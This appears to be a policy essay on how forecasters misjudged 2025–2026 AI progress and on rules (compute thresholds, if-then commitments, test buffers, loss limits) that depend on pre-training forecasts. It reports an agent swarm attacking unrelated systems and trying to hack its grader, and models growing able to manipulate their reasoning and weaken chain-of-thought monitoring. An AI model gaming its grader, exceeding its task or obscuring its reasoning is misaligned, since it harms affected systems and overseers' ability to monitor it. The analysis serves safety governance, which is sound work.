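Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the coming year's progress. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, and the record on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. The record on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 55% to 71.7%. Some respondents seem to have based their answers on the old 55% record on SWE-bench Verified, which stayed in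 the survey for several weeks.

OpenAI had o3's scores before anyone else, so part of the public's surprise came from a lack of information. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a dated forecast of what its reasoning models would score. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether o1 and o3 also did better than the company expected.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

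However, Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a closely related skill. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that a small team taught the model to find and patch software flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation (writing programs that use a flaw to take control of a system). Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in patching flaws also help with exploiting them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this earlier training carried over to Mythos Preview.

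There were partial signs. Claude's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, rose from 35.9% to 76.5% with ten attempts per problem in the first nine months of 2025. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws. Anthropic asked it to build working attacks using flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

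Another test used a five-level scale to grade the crashes that models could cause in about a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control, on ten fully patched targets.

Two successes in several hundred attempts are a warning, because they show that the model has the ability to some degree. But this warning came at most a few weeks before the stronger model, which left little time to act on it.

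Anthropic seems to have expected something like this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In its post on the Firefox work, it wrote that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long. The post appeared as Mozilla announced its fixes on 6 March (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives the date). But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. The post doesn't mention the new model. Anthropic may have based the prediction on older models alone, but the prediction can't count as a forecast made before the result existed.

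Anthropic's testers also seemed surprised. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* reports that Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Claude for such dangers, told Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* describes Carlini as "staggered". During training, Anthropic had seen signs that the model would be very strong in general, and it was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. This is evidence that Anthropic had a general warning, but not that it forecast the model's ability to take over browsers.

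Mythos Preview's jump in cyber capability was large but not extreme. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance in exploiting flaws was clear, but Epoch AI was less sure that the model had improved at finding them. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level by May, but Anthropic was also giving defenders up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

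The public learned of the model six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the technical details, since more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That reason doesn't apply to what improved the model's general abilities, which Anthropic attributes to human research rather than help from AI. Anthropic withholds those details as "research-sensitive", though it told some external reviewers more, so outsiders can't judge whether to expect another jump of the same size.

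*Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, criticises Anthropic for issuing a new version of its safety policy without cyber risk as a major category, even though the company already knew about the model. It also raises the more charitable possibility that Anthropic deliberately moved cyber risk to its programme for sharing the model with defenders.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (the people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were mostly somewhat too optimistic.

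| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in December 2024 | AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | Models complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
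| Authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

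Much of Todd's own error came from often putting his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. It did, so those forecasts were too low. The five misses in the table are therefore not independent. Anyone who bet on the slower trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue at once, and would have been more accurate on all three if progress had slowed.

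Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

The AI Digest survey is a useful check because its respondents already expected fast progress. Half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Record at the time, including o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
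|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, with human experts at 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

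The respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too high on a third, so not every informed group underestimated AI. One of their worst forecasts was on hacking, a few months before Mythos Preview. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny, so the error was partly about what companies would disclose.

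### Virology

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various dangerous abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory procedures. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

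*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own areas of expertise, while o3 scored 43.8%.

OpenAI had shown o3's scores on other tests in December 2024, before it released the model. The experts may therefore have been wrong partly about a model that already existed but that no virologist outside the company could try. A cheap test of the models then available might have helped the experts as much as a better theory of AI progress.

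The mistake also affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. A model had already done that, so by the experts' own estimates the risk was about five times their baseline.

In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with physical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They did so even though models had reached the virology score more than five years earlier than forecast. Superforecasters predicted this trial better than the biosecurity and virology experts did, but they were among the worst in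 Todd's comparison. A regulator therefore can't rely on one type of forecaster for every question.

### Direction, date and kind

Almost all of these people correctly expected scores, revenue and risk to rise. Most of their large errors were about timing, such as forecasts of 2054 for a Millennium problem and after 2030 for virology. A government that believed those dates would have made the right plans far too late.

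Forecasts are less often wrong about the kind of capability that will emerge, but such errors can be worse because people then plan for the wrong thing. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. A model could trigger the higher rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they gave too little thought to whether models could help beginners.

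One such event is weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy, since things with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The same respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher cyber rating and 65% to a higher autonomy rating. If the three events were independent, the chance of all three happening would be about 12%, which is unlikely but not enough to discredit the forecasts.

Mythos Preview was surprising mainly for its timing. People had expected models to learn exploitation eventually, but Mythos Preview did so about seven months ahead of the trend.

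### Early forecasts and hindsight

Company leaders' predictions have tended to come true late. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. Progress has also been 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, though its revenue forecast was too low.

Company leaders surely have better information, because they can see unreleased models. But they also gain from optimism, which attracts investors and staff, and someone who always predicts that advances are imminent will seem insightful whenever progress speeds up. Eighteen months of acceleration therefore can't show whether leaders' forecasts reflect better information or habitual optimism. Their public remarks are also less precise than survey answers, so whoever scores them has more room to be generous.

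Insiders' warnings can also look more precise in retrospect than they were. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that progress in cybersecurity "could become quite fast". That was correct, but it included no date or measure, so almost any later advance would have confirmed it. Anthropic's own staff were surprised by how many old Firefox flaws Opus 4.6 could reproduce. Selective publication can also make a developer's forecasting record look better than it is. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-4 that mostly worked, but outsiders would see the same record if it had made others that failed and never mentioned them.

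### What outsiders still can't see

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) cites a warning from Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that AI could take over AI research inside a company without anyone outside noticing. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. About half of the proofs were unconfirmed when OpenAI released them. Readers could check the proofs but couldn't test the model.

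Governments have at times given up chances to examine AI systems. Bello notes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute. China's final 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems, which the draft had covered.

Failed runs are even harder to see. Suppose a company forecasts five training runs, and two go badly and are never released as products. The public sees three models close to the trend and concludes that forecasting works well, but the company knows that two of its five forecasts failed. Marin publishes its runs, including their instabilities, but the leading companies don't.

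Test results can also mislead outsiders who do receive them. Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves without human help. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none could do so. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Outsiders who saw only the scores, and not the test design or its upper limit, would have missed both problems.

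A company could do much to help the public foresee capabilities that would otherwise surprise it. Before a large run, it could record forecasts of the model's performance on specific dangerous tasks, with dates and ranges. During the run, it could report results from partly trained models, including rare successes such as Opus 4.6's two in several hundred attempts. It could also report when staff start using the model, and later disclose which forecasts and runs failed.

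Developers could share much of this in confidence with a regulator or independent reviewers, as happened with some details about Mythos Preview. That would address the concern about competitors that made OpenAI hesitate to publish its losses. Anthropic also let government organisations test Mythos Preview before release, so it did not keep the model completely secret.

For flaws they couldn't yet disclose, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches the code, so the company can prove what it had written without revealing it early. A developer could do the same with a forecast, publishing the hash before training and the forecast itself after release. But a hash proves only that a document existed, so a company could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal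 only the one that came true. To prevent this, someone independent would have to keep a register of the hashes and insist on seeing every forecast.

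## Rules that need a forecast before training

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule that takes effect before training depends on a forecast. Some rules need only an estimate of training compute, which the developer controls. Others need a prediction of what the finished model will be able to do, or whether safeguards will be ready in time.

| Rule | What someone must predict | How far ahead | Cost of an error |
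|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | That the models above a fixed amount of compute will be the risky ones | Years, until lawmakers revise it | Dangerous models escape, or harmless ones use up the regulator's time |
| Duty to notify the regulator | How much compute a training run will use | Months | Late notice and possibly a fine |
| Estimates of when models will reach a risk tier | The date of the next level of danger | A year or more | Safeguards come too late, or the company pays for them too early |
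| If-then commitment | That safeguards will be ready when a model needs them | As long as they take to build | A pause or a broken promise |
| Tests at set intervals | How fast an ability can rise between two tests | One interval | No warning, or false alarms |
| Licence or safety case before training | What the finished model will be able to do | The whole of training | Approval of a dangerous model, or a ban on a useful one |

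### Compute thresholds

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since drawn on the California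 law, and that California still has decisions to make, including which companies to cover.

Lawmakers who choose such a number are predicting that compute will continue to distinguish riskier models from safer ones for as long as the law is in force. But the compute used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, growth covers the tenfold difference between the two thresholds in about 17 months. At the same rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run when the law passed would be a twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later, and many smaller companies could reach it.

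The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter saw this problem in 2025. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. But estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. The experts urged the Commission to use its power to change the threshold, but the July 2026 text of the Act still has the same number.

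The opposite error, missing a capable model, is more dangerous. Magic reported a training recipe that matched a leading open model's loss with about 50 times less compute. With that saving, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold between the two would have covered only the older model. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to reason when answering a user.

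Lawmakers in both California and the EU expected their rules to miss some models. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. In the EU, the Commission can place a smaller model under the stricter rules on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if someone notices the model first.

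### Telling the regulator before training

The duty to notify requires a forecast only of total training compute, which is the easiest to make. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can learn this before training begins. Because developers reserve their chips in advance, they should estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run. They should report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it.

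A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute. Suppose it plans to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decides to add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two-week notification period begins when the developer learns that it will cross the threshold. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model anyway and may fine the developer. The European Commission says its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

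This forecast is reliable because it concerns what the developer will put into the model. It gives the Commission early notice that a large model is coming but little information about what the model will do.

A developer has to make a harder forecast when it argues that its model should be exempt. It can support its case with predicted benchmark scores, for example from scaling laws. The European Commission also advises it to describe the model's data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The developer has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Existing or planned safeguards don't count, because the model still poses risks that its developer must keep assessing and reducing.

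These predictions are weakest when the forecast score is close to the scores of the leading models. The best forecasts across large jumps in compute missed single test scores by about 4 percentage points on average, and they covered models before most of their later training. If a developer forecasts 60% on a test where the leading models score 65%, the 5-point gap is barely larger than the average error. The developer also gains from forecasting low. The Commission can withdraw an exemption if the information was misleading or the facts change substantially, so it has a remedy once the real scores are known.

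### Estimating when a model will reach a risk tier

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to forecast risk. Each company must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) includes a section for these estimates in a template that companies can adapt.

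AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that defining the tiers in advance is useful because the company must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it has a finished model to sell. This benefit remains even if the forecast dates are wrong.

Forecast dates matter for preparing safeguards, but the middle estimate is the wrong one to plan around. Suppose a company gives a 30% chance of reaching the next tier within nine months and a 50% chance within 14 months, and its safeguards take nine months to build. If it starts now, it has a 30% chance of being late. Waiting five months, to finish by the middle estimate, raises that chance to 50%.

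The Code also requires a company to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable. The company must apply a safety margin that accounts for several uncertainties, including how accurate similar past assessments were. This is sensible, because a company whose last estimate was a year too late should leave a larger margin next time. The experts who misjudged when AI would match the best virology team would have needed a margin of more than five years.

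### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before continuing to develop or deploy it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was built on one. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level.

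The attraction is that people who expect a danger next year and people who expect it in twenty years can sign the same promise. But the developer still needs enough warning to build the safeguards. If the safeguards take nine months to build and the warning comes six weeks before the danger, the developer has to pause for seven and a half months or break its promise. Claude Opus 4.6's rare successes at attacking a browser gave at most a few weeks' warning of Mythos Preview.

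Developers also can't predict when some safeguards will be ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, includes "moonshot" research into protecting models from the best-resourced attackers. A company can't promise to finish such research by the time a model crosses a threshold, because nobody knows how long it will take or whether it will work.

Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't follow the recommendations alone. Its stated reason is that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy is also less definite than the old one about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards will then be needed. It gives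 no detailed list of either, because Anthropic doesn't think anyone can specify them yet.

The policy still contains a promise to delay, but this one depends on a forecast about other companies. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will hold back its own such model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition about competitors is met.

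Even deciding whether a model can automate AI research may require a forecast. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, compared with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Someone therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the AI. If more compute and better methods normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI would not meet the threshold if it only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

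### How an ability can rise between two tests

A developer that tests its models at intervals assumes that no dangerous ability will appear and mature between tests. Early company policies measured the interval in effective compute, so that both better methods and larger training runs counted toward it.

Take a developer that tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Assume that the odds of success on a dangerous task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) follow a power law:

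Odds = (C/C₅₀)^s

C is effective compute, C₅₀ is the amount at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how steeply the success rate rises with compute. If success goes from 10% to 90% over a threefold increase in compute, s is 4. If the same improvement takes a hundredfold increase, s is about 0.95.

| Test | Ability that arrives over a threefold rise | Ability that arrives over a hundredfold rise |
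|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 8% |
| Second, at 4 times the compute | 96% | 25% |
| Third, at 16 times the compute | over 99.9% | 55% |

The first test gives the same result in both cases, but in one the developer has at least one more fourfold rise during which to prepare, while in the other the next model it tests has almost mastered the task.

More frequent tests would help. With a test at every 1.4-fold rise, the fast ability would score about 8%, 26%, 58%, 85% and 96%. But the developer would have to run four times as many tests, and thorough tests take weeks of skilled work. The EU's Code offers a compromise, in which companies run lighter, automated tests at points they choose in advance and follow up with fuller tests if the results are worrying.

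### What a safety buffer buys

A safety buffer sets the warning level below the point where a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy used a buffer of six times the effective compute, with tests at every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a test takes place just before the model reaches the warning level. The next test comes after effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the model becomes dangerous. If the buffer were smaller than the interval between tests, a model could become dangerous before the next test.

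If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as industry averages suggest, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in about two months and by a factor of six in about ten. The sixfold buffer would therefore give two to ten months of warning, depending on when the test fell. A developer that needs nine months to prepare safeguards would usually not finish them in time.

Even when the buffer works perfectly, it puts some models under strict safeguards before any model needs them. If each new model uses four times as much effective compute as the last, a sixfold buffer does this to one or two models, and a hundredfold buffer to three or four. Applying the safeguards early can delay each of these models, take security staff away from other work and lead to refusals of legitimate requests.

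The developer has to turn the buffer into a test score, which requires knowing how quickly the ability will arrive. Suppose a 50% success rate would be dangerous. A model six times below that level scores about 15% on the slow ability in the table and 0.08%, or about one success in 1,300 attempts, on the fast one.

If the developer sets the alarm at 15% and the ability turns out to be fast, the intended sixfold buffer in effective compute is only 1.5-fold. With tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the first model to set off the alarm would already be dangerous about 70% of the time. If the developer sets the alarm at 0.08% and the ability turns out to be slow, the alarm goes off about 1,800 times below the dangerous level of effective compute instead of six times below it. At ninefold annual growth, that is about two and a half years earlier than intended.

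Better forecasting could narrow this range. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method worked at most 4.3 times ahead, less than the sixfold buffer. Van Adrichem and colleagues' method of giving hints worked across a thousandfold gap. If it also worked for dangerous tasks, a buffer could have a much firmer basis, but they have not tried it on any.

### What became of Anthropic's intervals and buffer

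Anthropic's successive policies show how hard these numbers were to keep.

| Version | When tests or reports are due | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months | Sixfold |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests after a fourfold rise or six months of post-training improvements | No fixed number |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra reports for some much riskier models | None |

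In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its latest tests were three days late and that some left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. One set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions because their methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

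It extended the three-month limit to six months because staff had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of thorough ones. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and informally estimate how further scaling would change the results. This was more honest than giving a number that nobody could justify, but it gave outsiders less to check.

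That argument became harder to make as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, it accepted that this precaution might be unnecessary because it couldn't measure how close the model was to the threshold.

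Under Anthropic's current policy, a Risk Report describes the dangers of the company's models as of a recent date. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. The policy has no interval based on compute.

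Under a calendar-based schedule, how much effective compute can grow between reports depends on the pace of progress. If it grows ninefold a year, it rises threefold in six months, which is less than the old fourfold limit. If it grows 90-fold a year, the rate in the earlier illustration of OpenAI's recent progress, it rises more than ninefold in six months. The extra reports reduce this problem, but they are required only after Anthropic recognises that a model is much riskier.

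### Licences and safety cases before training

A government could go further and require a developer to have a licence or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) before training starts. The strongest reason to act this early is that training may itself be dangerous, because someone could steal the finished model before its release, or the model could escape its developer's control.

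California considered a rule of this kind in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. An early version let a developer avoid some duties by determining before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. A California Assembly committee analysis proposed removing this "limited duty exemption" and adding outside audits from 2028. Without the exemption, the bill depended less on developers' forecasts of what their models could not do.

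Such forecasts are hard to defend even for models that exist. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. With better software around it, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

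In a safety case, a developer can avoid part of this problem by assuming that the model will be dangerous and showing that the developer's security is good enough to contain it. The developer can test this security before training, but still has to decide how capable a model it must withstand.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argue that forecasts are hidden in rules that appear to rely only on testing. If a company continues training because its current model passed, it is predicting that the next model will be safe too, at least until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list seven assumptions behind that prediction:

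1. Evaluators have considered every way the next model could cause harm.
2. Their test tasks are a good measure of the early signs of danger.
3. A model can't become dangerous without showing those signs first.
4. Evaluators have drawn out the current model's full ability.
5. The signs appear far enough ahead for a scheduled test to catch them.
6. Evaluators know about everything that could make the next model stronger, including better data and methods.
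7. They can turn all this into an accurate forecast.

The fifth assumption has the same test-interval problem. The warning signs and the danger might also appear together because one improvement causes both, and then testing more often wouldn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how narrow the gap can be, since only Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network.

Some of the assumptions are weaker than others. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could track the causes of progress if developers had to report them honestly, and that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. They are most doubtful about models that act on their own, which might find a way to cause harm that no human tester had considered. On the seventh assumption, they wrote in 2024 that forecasters had no track record. Forecasters now have a good one for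 training loss but still lack one for dangerous capabilities.

They want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, outside experts to check the reasoning, and development to stop if the justification is inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so the rule as written would probably halt work on the most advanced models now. People who think the next model is very unlikely to be catastrophic will consider a halt excessive, while those who think the risk is substantial will see no reason to let developers proceed on an unsupported forecast.

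### A crude filter for closer study

Compute thresholds have a modest defence against these objections. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable measure for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not predict which ones are dangerous, and better evidence can then correct the choice.

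The Commission treats a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, the same way when it decides whether a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, while a model below the threshold does if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

Using a threshold only to trigger a closer look is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, as long as the closer look takes little staff time. If 300 models passed 10²⁵ FLOP and the EU's AI safety unit had the 100 staff that the Code's drafters recommended, each model would get about four months of one person's time a year. That might be enough to dismiss an ordinary model but not to investigate a dangerous one. Raising the threshold would leave more time for each remaining model, but it would miss more small, capable ones.

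The defence works less well for models below the threshold, because they normally get no closer review that could reveal the mistake. A regulator could reduce this risk by adding a second filter based on test scores, so that a small model with unusually high scores is also reviewed. For a related reason, the Code's drafters suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on capabilities, to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. But a filter based on test scores needs a model to test, so before training the regulator would still have to rely on compute or the developer's forecast.

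## The 2026 proposals to limit models by pretraining loss

A rule could also be based on pretraining loss, which developers can forecast more accurately than test scores. They can also monitor it during a run and stop at an agreed value. Under a loss limit, companies would commit not to train or use models with a loss below that value until they had met certain safety conditions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting models by pretraining loss on 22 November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan both replied within two weeks.

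### The case for slowing down

The proposal came out of a debate that Anthropic's chief executive opened in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet.

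Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He believes that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
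3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

About a week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had taken a similar position in *An Alien Mind*, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought the strongest argument on the other side was that defenders will need much smarter models to protect against other people's AI.

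Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Amodei's essay gives this doubt some support, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

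In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still opposed stopping or pausing development altogether. Limiting the pace of progress requires a way to measure it. Pachocki had named a concrete measure, but thezvi complained that Anthropic had not.

### What Pachocki proposed

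His plan, in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, amounts to the following steps:

1. Developers adopt loss as a measure that they can track across companies.
2. They agree on how to evaluate models that reach the range of about 0.68 to 0.70, and on how to look for holes in the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses such models.
3. They set a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and specify what they must achieve before going beyond it.
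4. They stay within the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches that milestone.
5. They set further limits in the same way.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons why the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

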